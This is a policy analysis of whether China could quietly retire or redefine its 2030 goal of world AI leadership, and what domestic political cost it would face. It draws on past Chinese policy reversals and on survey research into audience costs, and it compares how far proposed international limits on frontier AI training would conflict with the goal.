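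*How (Un)popular is COVID-Zero?*, by Doshay, Guang and colleagues, found that in October and November 2022 people who had been through quarantine trusted the government less than those who had not, although average trust was still around seven out of ten or higher. Most respondents wanted officials to adjust the zero-COVID policy, and few wanted them to scrap it. Writing after the protests began, the researchers thought China's leaders might feel stuck because giving way could make them look weak, but the leaders gave way within days.

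The public relations firm Edelman has a longer series, although its index averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. China scored 83 in a survey from November 2021, according to China Daily's *Trust in govt reaches record 91% in China* (2022). It scored 77 in 2025 and 80 in 2026, the highest or joint highest of 28 countries both times (Edelman, 2026). By this measure, any lasting damage from the reversal was small.

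An experiment during the reversal did find that reminding people of the old case for zero-COVID somewhat lowered their ratings of the government. For *Twisted tongue* (2025), Yang and Zhu showed Xinhua reports to Chinese internet users in December 2022 and asked them to rate the government's COVID record on a seven-point scale. People who read only a reasoned case for reopening gave ratings that did not differ significantly from those of people who read about astronomy. Ratings were 0.16 points lower, about an eighth of a standard deviation, among people who first read the reasoned case for zero-COVID from a month earlier.

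That is a small effect, measured moments after people had read two contradictory reports. It would probably be even smaller for the 2030 AI goal. Everyone in China had lived under zero-COVID and heard the arguments for it daily, whereas senior officials have hardly repeated the AI goal in years.

Surveys in China are also a poor guide to how much support the government has. When asked directly, around 90% of people typically say they support the Party. Researchers can hide individual answers by asking people only how many statements on a list they agree with, and support then drops to 50 to 70%, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. Li (2025), in *Political Trust in China*, notes that other experiments found less concealment, so scholars still disagree about the size of the problem. A fall in trust is more informative than its level, provided people are about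 as frank from one year to the next. They may have been less frank after the police crackdown on the protests, in which case surveys would understate how far trust fell.

### Which responses would resemble giving up the AI goal?

The four cases show four different ways to deal with an awkward goal, and each has a plausible AI version.

| Response | Case | What officials gave up | What they kept | AI version |
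|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence with continued effort | Made in China 2025 | The name and some provocative terms | The industrial policy | Stop mentioning 2030 and keep funding the strongest models |
| Omission with an explanation | 2020 growth target | One year's number | Growth as an aim, and easier targets for jobs | Say that AI has changed too much for the old deadline to make sense |
| Redefinition of the measure | Carbon intensity | The old way of counting | A binding target, and a claim of success | Treat adoption or open models as world leadership |
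| Outright reversal | Zero-COVID | Lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine | The claim that Xi had been right throughout | Halt the training of models above a set capability |

Beijing has so far treated the 2030 AI goal mostly with silence, and with some redefinition as official targets have moved towards adoption. This happened without any need for foreign demands, and it has not slowed Chinese AI. Officials have not yet omitted the goal and explained why. That would be the most honest way to retire it, and the 2017 plan's adjustment clause leaves room for it.

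In the first three responses, officials give up the goal as a public promise while Chinese companies and laboratories carry on as before. Xi could likewise drop the 2030 deadline and let Chinese labs train whatever they liked. He could also change policy without giving up the goal, by accepting a halt on some kinds of frontier AI while still saying that China would lead the world by 2030, for example in robots and industrial uses.

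### A deadline that officials kept

The four cases are a biased sample, because they were chosen as goals that Beijing did not keep to. They can show that Chinese leaders are able to abandon or relax a goal, but not how often they do. The 2020 deadline for ending extreme rural poverty is a useful check, because the leadership kept to it at great expense.

In 2015, Xi set a 2020 deadline for ending rural poverty and made it a personal cause. The pandemic threatened this target as well as the growth target, since lockdowns kept migrant workers from their jobs. Yet Li Keqiang reaffirmed the poverty target in the same speech in which he dropped the growth target, as Xinhua's *China Firm on Achieving Development Goals of 2020* (2020) reported. The China-Britain Business Council (2020) listed "elimination of poverty among all rural residents" among that year's main targets, alongside the jobs target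 Li had just reduced.

In February 2021 Xi declared complete victory over rural poverty. He said that nearly 99 million rural people had escaped poverty in eight years, that governments had spent almost 1.6 trillion yuan on the campaign, and that more than 1,800 people had died working on it. Officials both set the poverty line, at about 4,000 yuan a year in 2020, and checked the results, so the claim of complete success deserves some caution, even though the spending and effort were real.

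The government also continued its anti-poverty work after the deadline. It still reports incomes separately for the counties it lifted out of poverty. Rural incomes there rose by 6.5% in 2025 after inflation, compared with 6.0% for rural China as a whole, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*.

The poverty deadline probably survived because officials could meet it by spending money and sending people to villages. They could count poor households one by one, and provincial leaders had signed pledges to deliver. Officials had no comparable way to make the economy grow by 5.6% during a pandemic or, by late 2022, to stop Omicron from spreading. Xi's personal backing can't by itself explain why the poverty deadline survived, because he backed zero-COVID just as strongly.

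The 2030 AI goal has little in common with the poverty target on these points. No number defines world leadership, no official must answer for the goal, and the result depends partly on American companies. It looks more like the growth target, which leaders gave up when events put it out of reach. But money can still buy a good deal of progress in AI, and the leadership could make the goal more like the poverty campaign. If Xi defined "world-leading" at the next Party Congress and told named officials to deliver it by 2030, the precedents for letting the goal lapse would be much less relevant.

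### Dropping a slogan and stopping an activity

Made in China 2025 is the only one of these cases in which a foreign government was pressing Beijing to restrain its own technology industries. Beijing kept the industrial policy that Washington wanted it to curb and dropped only the slogan, which Washington had not asked it to do. Negotiators seeking a limit on frontier AI therefore have little reason to care whether Chinese leaders still talk about leading the world in AI, since Beijing could drop the 2030 goal without closing any data centres.

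The end of zero-COVID shows that Xi's government can stop a huge activity almost overnight, even one he has just defended, but it is a weak precedent for a limit on frontier AI training. Lockdowns were making people poorer and angrier, so ending them brought immediate relief to most households and businesses, despite the deaths that followed. Halting frontier training would immediately hurt companies and perhaps the armed forces, and the benefit would be a disaster that didn't happen. Chinese leaders would need a different reason to accept a halt, such as fear of losing control of the technology or a credible promise that American labs would stop too.

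The carbon target may be the most instructive case for how Beijing would treat a limit on AI training after agreeing to it, because officials had likewise accepted a numerical restraint on something the economy depended on. After the five-year period ended with the target missed, they changed what counted towards it and explained the change only in a footnote. They could do the same with a ceiling on training computation unless the parties had agreed in advance what counts as training and how to add up the computation.

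Outsiders noticed the carbon change because China publishes figures for coal, oil, gas and cement, from which Myllyvirta could recalculate the old measure. Inspectors checking a limit on computing would need comparable records of chips and electricity while a model was still in training, rather than five years later.

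## Would Chinese leaders pay a price at home for setting the goal aside?

Chinese leaders would probably suffer very little political damage at home if they quietly let the 2030 goal lapse. They might suffer a good deal more if they appeared to give it up on American orders. But most of that damage would come from looking weak in front of the United States, and they would suffer it even if the State Council had never set a date.

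### What an audience cost is

The idea of an audience cost comes from the study of military crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a public contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost at home, which grows as the confrontation goes on. This makes threats informative, because a leader who doesn't intend to fight has good reason to stop early, and one who keeps escalating probably means it. A leader can also become trapped if backing down becomes worse for them than fighting.

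Fearon distinguished audience costs from the loss of whatever is in dispute, a distinction that Snyder and Borghard (2011) consider essential in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. If a leader concedes a disputed island, people will be angry about losing it whatever he said beforehand. The audience cost is only the extra anger he faces because he had threatened to fight for it.

The same distinction applies to AI. If China fell well behind the United States, many Chinese people would be unhappy even if their government had never promised to lead. The 2030 goal would account only for the extra unhappiness caused by the broken promise.

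Political scientists give two main reasons why people might punish a leader for not carrying out a threat. Other governments will take the country less seriously next time, and a leader whose bluff fails may be bad at the job in general. A missed AI target could plausibly damage a leader's reputation for competence, but it would do little to the credibility of China's threats, because the plan didn't contain any.

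### Who could punish a Chinese leader?

Fearon expected democratic leaders to face higher audience costs, because voters can remove them. Weeks (2008) replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most autocrats also depend on people who could remove them, usually senior officials or army officers. These insiders have to coordinate to remove a leader. Each might prefer a new one, but anyone who moves alone is likely to end up in prison, so nobody wants to act without being confident that others will follow.

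In Weeks's account, whether insiders can act against a leader depends largely on whether he controls the security services and appointments. He can use the security services to find plotters before they make contact with one another, and he can surround himself with appointees who owe him their jobs and would probably lose them if he fell.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not fully control the KGB or the party's top bodies. The men who removed him in 1964 first secured the KGB's cooperation and majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium, as the Politburo was then known. Nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and outsiders had no reason to think he faced a serious challenge.

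Weeks grouped stable single-party states with regimes whose elites can punish a leader. In her tests on military disputes, democracies were not significantly better than most autocracies at making their threats believed. This evidence is indirect because she inferred audience costs from regime type. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* points out that scholars have lacked a way to measure them separately.

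The single-party label also fits China less well than it did in 2008. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and at the 2022 Party Congress Xi filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. By Weeks's criteria, he has become more like leaders whose colleagues can't easily punish them.

Even in a more collective system, senior officials seem very unlikely to risk plotting against a leader over an AI deadline. Khrushchev faced criticism at home for removing Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, according to newspaper reports that Weeks cites, but he stayed in power for almost two more years. Letting a technology goal lapse would be a much smaller humiliation, though it might add to the complaints against a leader already in trouble for other reasons.

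Ordinary people put pressure on the government differently, through protest. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, studied protests against foreign countries, which are dangerous for the authorities because a crowd can turn against the government and is hard to disperse. Beijing can show foreigners that it would find concessions difficult by allowing these protests, or that it wants to calm things down by stopping them. It allowed them in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided.

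The anger can matter without reaching the streets. In the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, a wave of online nationalism drew foreign attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China seized the shoal, according to *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026).

Chinese officials therefore have a reason to exaggerate how far the public limits them. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, they cite popular nationalism as a limit on compromise even though the government can do much to control opinion. If a Chinese negotiator said the public would never forgive the loss of the 2030 goal, an American counterpart could reasonably ask for some sign that the public was thinking about the goal.

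### A rough calculation

For each group that might object, the expected price is the chance that the group notices and can punish the leader, multiplied by the damage if it does:

expected price = (chance × damage) for the public + the same for the Party elite + the same for ministries and firms

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the calculation works. Damage runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means the leader loses power. The example assumes that leaders stop mentioning the goal and let 2030 pass.

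| Group | Chance that it notices and can punish | Damage if it does | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| The Party elite | 2% | 40 | 0.8 |
| Ministries and firms that gain from the goal | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

The public's chance is low because few people would notice if a deadline passed without comment. Senior Party members would all notice, but their chance is 2% because it is hard for them to act. Ministries and firms would also notice and could easily carry out other policies more slowly, but this would do the leader little harm.

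The total depends heavily on the elite's chance of being able to punish the leader. If that chance were 10% instead of 2%, the total would rise from 2.0 to 5.2. Outsiders know little about it because elite politics in Beijing is secret. The calculation also treats the groups as separate, although a public outcry would make it safer for rivals in the Party to act against the leader.

### What happened when researchers asked Chinese people

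*To War or Not to War* (2025), an article about Japan, points out that most experiments on audience costs have used American respondents, who often have no direct stake in the dispute. Several researchers have run such experiments in China, though. They can't observe whether anyone punishes a leader, but they can test whether people disapprove when the government breaks its word.

Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults online in three waves in 2014 and 2015 for *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2021). According to their 2018 preprint, 3,261 people in the first two waves read about a country that invades its neighbour. The researchers randomly varied the invader's government, motive and strength, and whether its victory would hurt China. One group then read that China stayed out, while the others read that China threatened or used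 force and later backed down.

Because Li and Chen copied an earlier American experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, they could compare the two countries. The table shows how much disapproval rose, in percentage points, compared with staying out from the start.

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
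| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and took casualties | 13 | 32 |

Chinese respondents punished inconsistency, though less than Americans did, and the gap widened as the crisis became more violent. The government lost less approval by sending forces and then withdrawing than by making a threat and doing nothing. Li and Chen suggest that people gave it some credit for showing strength. Most of the extra disapproval after a verbal threat came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, and the fall in outright approval was not statistically significant.

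The sample was younger, better educated and more urban than China as a whole. Disapproval rose by 14 points among people aged 30 and over but by only about 5 among younger people. It rose by 11 points among people outside the Communist Party and by about 6 among members. If the difference between members and non-members is real, the people closest to power are more forgiving, which is some evidence against the theory that insiders punish leaders.

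The third wave is more relevant to the AI goal because its scenario involves no threats. Another 2,114 people read about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. In one version China stayed out, in another it promised troops and sent them, and in the other two it broke its promise or withdrew halfway. The mission failed in every version. Disapproval was about 16% when China stayed out and nearly the same when it kept its promise, but 25% when it broke its promise or left early.

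Li and Chen also asked people why they disapproved of the broken peacekeeping promise. Of the 256 who gave a usable answer, 158 mentioned China's international reputation or credibility. Only 49 said the mission's failure would hurt Chinese interests, and 33 thought China had a duty to help.

Disapproval does little harm to a government if people don't act on it. In the third wave, 40% of respondents said they would do nothing or could do nothing if they disliked China's foreign policy. Another 17% would complain on social media, 14% would complain to friends, 11% would complain to the government, and 2% mentioned protest. A further 15% had no complaint about the policy.

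Party members with degrees were the most willing to act, at 50%, mostly by posting online or complaining through official channels. Li and Chen treat this group as the closest available proxy for the few hundred people who choose China's leaders. It is a poor proxy, because very few of the Party's roughly 100 million members have any say in who runs it.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how the wording of a threat changes people's reactions in China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, defined as vague and ultimately empty threats. The 2030 goal is not a threat, but its wording is similarly vague, so officials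 could probably keep talking for years about leading the world without anyone holding them to it.

### What softens the reaction

The government can also explain itself. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran a survey experiment in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They tested several things that leaders could say or do when making concessions, and compared approval with that for concessions alone. Approval rose when leaders did any of the following:

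- threatened economic sanctions instead of force
- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country
- mentioned what a conflict would cost China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

Approval fell below its starting level when China backed down under American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that an American attempt to force China to back down could leave its leaders less free to do so.

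Weiss and Dafoe also found that people approved more of restraint when propaganda connected it with future success or recalled the injustices that foreigners had inflicted on China. A leader could use the first argument almost unchanged for AI, by saying that China is building its strength patiently and that the final result matters more than the date.

The second argument is riskier. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. People may accept an old injustice as a reason for patience but expect their leaders to respond to a provocation. If state media turned Xi's complaints about other countries' security restrictions on AI into a campaign against American chip controls, he would find a later compromise with Washington harder to defend.

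All these explanations concern a dispute in which China visibly gives way. Officials who let a development target lapse might not need to explain anything, and an explanation would draw attention to the lapse.

### Do people mind the broken word or the result?

Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for cases in which a public punished its leader for an empty threat, and found hardly any. The cases they studied most closely include the Cuban missile crisis, the war between China and India, the Suez crisis, and the Iran hostage crisis. They give four reasons why such punishment, known as audience costs, rarely matters, and three of them apply to the AI goal.

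Leaders seldom commit themselves clearly. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what would happen or when, so they can later say that the threat didn't cover the event or that some minor action fulfilled it. The goal of being "world-leading overall" in AI by 2030 gives Chinese officials at least as much room for interpretation.

The public also cares more about the policy than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which people who had opposed a hard line punished their leader for failing to carry it out. In the few cases where they found the public punishing a leader for backing down, it had been hawkish before the leader made any threat. If that is right, Chinese people who want their country to lead in AI would be angry if it fell behind, but the 2017 goal would not make anyone else care.

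National honour is a separate matter, since a government that fails to resist a rival can lose face even if it never promised to resist. Of their points, this one matters most for AI, because it implies that surrendering to the United States would be unpopular with or without the 2030 goal.

Their fourth reason is that authoritarian opponents don't understand democratic audience costs in the way the theory requires. This matters less here because the question is what Chinese leaders would lose at home, not whether a foreign government would notice.

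Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger raised a related problem in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016). The usual experiment compares a leader who makes a threat and backs down with one who stays out of the dispute. People who dislike the first leader may object to the broken threat or to the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger separated the two objections in an American experiment and concluded that earlier studies had probably overstated how much people care about inconsistency.

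Supporters of the theory have good replies to some of this. Leaders who expect to be punished heavily for a bluff will avoid bluffing, so historians will find few leaders who were punished, even if the fear of punishment is strong. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who reads about the broken threat. The peacekeeping survey also counters much of Kertzer and Brutger's objection. The Chinese government lost no approval when it made a promise and kept it, so the rise in disapproval must have come from breaking the promise or leaving the job unfinished.

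The evidence on reputation is more mixed. In Li and Chen's third wave, 78% of those who answered a general question said that national reputation was very important and that countries must honour their commitments. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) argues the opposite. People may well say that honesty matters when a survey has just described a broken promise, but they probably think about China's credibility less often in ordinary life.

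Chinese people probably dislike it when their government breaks a clear promise. But the largest effects in Li and Chen's surveys were 12 or 13 percentage points, under conditions that made the inconsistency impossible to miss. Snyder and Borghard are more persuasive on whether this dislike changes what leaders do, since most of the people surveyed didn't plan to do more than complain.

### From a threat to a development target

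Several features of the experiments would make the reaction to a lapsed AI goal weaker than the results suggest.

Respondents read about the promise and its breach within a few minutes of each other, but Chinese people would have to remember the 2030 goal from 2017 or hear about it again. Senior leaders now hardly mention it. People who work in AI policy surely know about the goal, but most others have probably never heard of it or have only a vague idea that the government wants China to lead.

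The promise in the peacekeeping scenario also differed from the AI goal because the United Nations was counting on Chinese troops, so failing to send them would let other countries down. The State Council addressed the 2017 plan to Chinese officials and companies. No foreign government depends on China becoming the world leader in AI, and several would prefer that it stop trying. Dropping the goal would therefore hardly cause the damage to China's credibility that most respondents complained about.

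Everyone can also see when a threat fails, because the invader stays and the Chinese forces go home. The 2030 goal has a final year, but no comparable event that would show everyone it had failed.

Competence is the one consideration that might apply fairly well here. If ordinary people came to believe that China had fallen far behind in AI, they might blame the leadership for wasting a national opportunity. They would more likely come to believe this from using AI products or losing a job than from comparing the 2017 plan with a benchmark.

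The peacekeeping promise and the trade war are the closest cases in these experiments to a broken development goal, and neither is very close. A much better guide would be an experiment in which everyone reads that China missed a climate or technology target, but only some read that it had promised to meet it.

### How much can Beijing hide?

Censorship makes people less likely to notice if leaders set the goal aside, and the government doesn't need to delete every criticism to achieve this. Research by Gary King and colleagues, which Li and Chen cite, found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of leaders and concentrated on posts that might lead to protest. A few engineers complaining online about a missed AI target would pose little threat by that standard.

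Chung (2025) found in *Strategic Censorship?* that the Chinese government suppresses news of neutral countries' trade complaints against it at international bodies, because these might make people worry that China really is breaking the rules. It allows limited attention to provocative complaints from hostile countries, because those make people defensive. Censors would probably treat news about the AI goal similarly. They would likely bury a neutral expert's finding that China had missed it, while an American politician's boast about the failure might be useful to them.

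*How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy*, a thesis from Duke University, compares several recent crises, including Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Nationalist anger on the social network Weibo grew most in the highly visible crises, and nationalist bloggers stirred it up more than state media did. The Chinese government escalated its response in those crises and held back in a less visible one. The thesis covers only a few cases, so other differences between them might explain the pattern, but the pattern fits the view that a quiet change of policy is much safer than a public one.

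Even so, control has limits. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021) collected more than 500,000 Weibo posts from the US–China trade war and found that they differed considerably from official messages. As the dispute went on, people wrote less about China's firm stand and more about the economy and the prospects for a deal. Censorship also can't hide anything from the Party elite, who receive internal reports and know what the leadership promised, though they may not be able to do anything about a broken promise.

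### Ministries and companies

The third group, officials with projects to fund, has the most direct interest in the goal. An official who wants money for a laboratory, or a mayor who wants to subsidise a chip factory, can argue that the country has to lead the world in AI by 2030. They could no longer use that argument if the leadership dropped the date.

Officials could find plenty of other targets in AI Plus and the 15th five-year plan, as Chongqing's planners did. The planning commission, which now coordinates AI Plus, may prefer the newer targets because the 2017 plan gave the leading role to the science ministry. Ministries would therefore have little reason to resist letting the 2030 date lapse, and most have already adapted to its disappearance from official speeches.

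Companies would care even less if Beijing set the goal aside. Alibaba and DeepSeek want customers, chips and freedom from interference, and none of these depends on the wording of the 2030 goal. They would object strongly to an order to stop training larger models, because it would cost them money and might leave them behind foreign competitors. The armed forces would have similar reasons to object. But they would all raise these objections even if the 2017 plan had never existed.

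Companies couldn't easily stop a determined leadership either. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. It was set to be the largest in history, and the company's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised regulators shortly before. Ministries and companies are better at slowing a policy than preventing it. They can ask for exemptions, interpret an order narrowly or report progress they haven't made.

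Dropping the goal would therefore cause minor trouble in the bureaucracy, perhaps a few months of lobbying over which plan should justify which budget. The same people would resist an actual restriction on AI far more, and a leader weighing one should count that resistance separately from any attachment to the 2030 date.

### Giving in to the United States

The experiments suggest that the reason for dropping the goal would matter more than the decision to drop it. Quek and Johnston's respondents accepted a concession more readly when it came with almost any explanation, but not when it followed American military threats. Those threats came in a conflict with Japan, which is much more frightening than a dispute about chips or training runs, so the trade war of 2018 and 2019 is a closer comparison.

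Yue surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens during that dispute, in August 2018 and January 2019. He randomly assigned them scenarios in which the government stood firm against American tariffs or backed down, then estimated how much of their reaction came from China's reputation for resolve and how much from the economic consequences. Concern for China's reputation made people favour standing firm, while economic losses pushed them towards backing down.

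In the first survey, economic losses carried less than a fifth as much weight as reputation. By the second, when the trade war had fully escalated, they carried about half as much. Among people with more favourable views of the United States, the two carried about equal weight. Public support for resisting America is therefore strong at first but weakens as economic losses grow. A Chinese leader who gave up some ambition in AI in return for relief from chip controls might find more understanding than nationalist posts on Weibo suggest, at least if people could see what they were getting.

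Elite opinion might be less forgiving. Weiss's study of five surveys found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall, and that internet users and elites were more hawkish still. Openly setting the goal aside would also give rivals in the Party a visible event that they could all blame on the same person, which they lack when a target merely lapses.

The invented numbers can show how much of this has to do with the goal. Suppose Washington publicly demands that China renounce its ambition to lead the world in AI, and Beijing agrees. Assume the agreement places no limit on AI, since a limit would have drawbacks of its own. More people would notice, and they would be angrier.

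| Group | Chance | Damage with the 2030 goal | Damage without it | Expected price with the goal | Expected price without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 15% | 30 | 26 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| The Party elite | 5% | 50 | 42 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Ministries and firms | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Setting the goal aside to obey Washington does four times as much political damage at home as letting it lapse quietly, but only 2.0 of the 8.0 comes from the goal itself. The other 6.0 comes from obeying Washington. This split rests on the assumption that most of the anger would be about surrender, and someone who thought Chinese people cared deeply about the 2030 promise would choose different numbers. The experiments give the assumption some support, because American threats reversed the effect in Quek and Johnston's survey, while breaking a promise to the United Nations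 moved opinion by about nine points.

American officials could unintentionally make setting the goal aside more politically damaging in China. If they announced that they had forced China to give up its plan to dominate AI, they would create the public moment of failure that the 2030 goal otherwise lacks. Chinese censors could block the announcement, but they would have trouble keeping it from the most influential people in Beijing.

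Other governments could also reduce the political damage to Xi from setting the goal aside. *Untying Hands* (Quek, 2021) studied how one side in a dispute can make it easier for the other to concede. For AI, this would probably mean accepting equal obligations and letting Beijing share the credit. Under a United Nations agreement with the same rules for American and Chinese companies, Xi could avoid mentioning 2030 and use several of the explanations that worked in the surveys: China is a peaceful country, an AI race would harm its development, and the UN asked both sides.

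## Which limits on frontier AI would conflict with the 2030 goal?

A freeze that kept each country at its present level would conflict most directly with the 2030 goal, because it would keep China in second place. Most other limits would conflict with it less, because "world-leading" describes how China compares with other countries, and a rule that holds everyone back equally doesn't stop China from leading. A common ceiling on training could even help China catch up.

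### What would China have to stop doing?

The most detailed proposal for a common ceiling is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). Runs of more than a hundredth of that size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. DeepSeek used about three times the ceiling to train V3, released in 2024, so Chinese labs would have to stop training anything close to their current models. They would also have to open every sizeable cluster of AI chips to inspectors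 and give up research on better training methods.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments enforce a similar ceiling, either by controlling who gets the hardware, for example through export controls, or by regulating how data centres use it. If they chose export controls, the ceiling would look to Beijing much like the American chip controls that already hold it back.

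In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public clearly supports building it. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so this narrow halt would stop only future work. Scher and colleagues want a broader halt that begins before anyone builds general AI that can automate AI research, which would affect work now under way. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

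The clearest recent text on mandatory testing is American. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of six American companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. If China accepted compulsory rules like those Amodei proposes, its labs could no longer publish models before testing was finished. They could still train whatever they liked, unless the rules also included the limits he wants on the speed of self-improvement.

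Bans on particular uses would conflict least with the 2030 goal. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). After Xi met President Trump in November 2026, the American treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The second understanding is much broader, but neither would make a Chinese lab cancel a training run.

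Nobody seems to have drafted a treaty for a freeze. The closest proposal is a slowdown designed to keep the United States ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that coordinated "pacing" would give companies time to make AI safe without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He says pacing does not mean halting training, and he wants to keep American chip controls on China. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't waste their advantage in computing power. A formal freeze would go further by requiring Chinese labs to stop increasing their computation while they were still behind.

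### Testing the limits against the goal

The table rates how much each limit would conflict with each part of the 2030 goal. The ratings are judgments and assume the United States accepts and keeps to the same limit.

| Part of the 2030 goal | Common training ceiling | Halt to superintelligence | Testing before release | Bans on particular uses | Freeze at present levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
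| World-leading theory | Low, but high with a research ban | Medium | None | None | Medium |
| World-leading technology | Low, and may help | Low | Low | None | High |
| World-leading applications | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Industry size | None | None | None | None | Low |
| Main centre of innovation | Low | Low | Low | None | Low for "a", high for "the" |
| Laws and safety | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | None |

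Limits on frontier AI would conflict little with the goals for industry and law. China has already passed the target for its core AI industry, and most of that revenue comes from applications such as phones and cars, which companies can go on selling with today's models. AI Plus's adoption targets don't require larger models either, since a factory using last year's model still counts as a user. Scher and colleagues would also allow exceptions to their ceiling for self-driving cars and medical technology. The 2017 plan's third step includes a more complete body of AI regulation, which could include rules from a treaty on testing.

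The 2030 goals for AI theory are harder to reconcile with limits. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, they include major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. A ceiling on computation alone wouldn't prevent these and might encourage them, since labs that can't use more chips have to find better methods, and Chinese labs have a lot of experience doing that. But Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research. Any run above their lower threshold could use only techniques on an approved list, and they might extend the restrictions to new kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, which could easily include brain-inspired AI. Treating both countries equally wouldn't resolve this conflict, because China has to achieve the breakthroughs whatever its rivals do.

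Testing before release could conflict with the goal if it restricts open-weight models, where China's claim to lead is strongest. A company can withdraw a closed model if testers later find a danger, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so testers would have good reason to be stricter with open models. A delay of a month or two wouldn't change the ranking if it applied to everyone. But if testers regularly told companies to keep their best models closed, Chinese labs would lose more than American ones.

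The rating for applications under a common ceiling depends on how many copies of a model each country can run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. He defines pacing as running research below full speed, for example by capping the computation that labs spend on it, while companies continue to deploy AI. If China put half its computing power into research and an American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else (8.5 against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). China could still reach 90% uptake, but even with equal models, it would be harder to say that its applications led the world if American companies had far more AI agents at work.

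A freeze would leave China as *a* main centre of AI innovation, which it arguably is already, but prevent it from becoming *the* primary one, so the disputed translation matters more here than anywhere else in the table.

The table omits some of the strongest Chinese objections to these limits because they have nothing to do with the 2030 goal. Chinese officials would probably dislike having American inspectors in their data centres under any circumstances. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing supports international AI safety and is also strongly committed to sovereignty and to building its own technology.

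### A freeze and a ceiling in figures

Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 100 units of computation and the follower's uses 10. Without an agreement, both would double every year, reaching 400 and 40 after two years. The next table shows where three agreements would leave them after two years. Each side gives up the difference between what it could have used and what the agreement allows. All the figures are invented.

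| Agreement | Leader's largest run | Follower's largest run | Gap | Leader gives up | Follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 | 10 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 300 | 30 |
| Common ceiling at the leader's level | 100 | 40 | 2.5 to 1 | 300 | 0 |
| Common ceiling at the follower's level | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 390 | 30 |

The follower gives up exactly the same amount under the freeze as under the low ceiling, but the freeze leaves it ten times behind, while the ceiling lets it draw level. A government that wanted AI only for its own hospitals and factories would have little reason to prefer either limit. One that had promised to lead the world would much prefer the ceiling, but so would any government worried about a rival army. The preference therefore doesn't depend on the 2030 goal.

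If the ceiling is set at the leader's level, the follower can keep doubling until it reaches 100 units, after about three years and four months. Until then the ceiling restricts only the leader, which is why an American government would find this version hard to accept.

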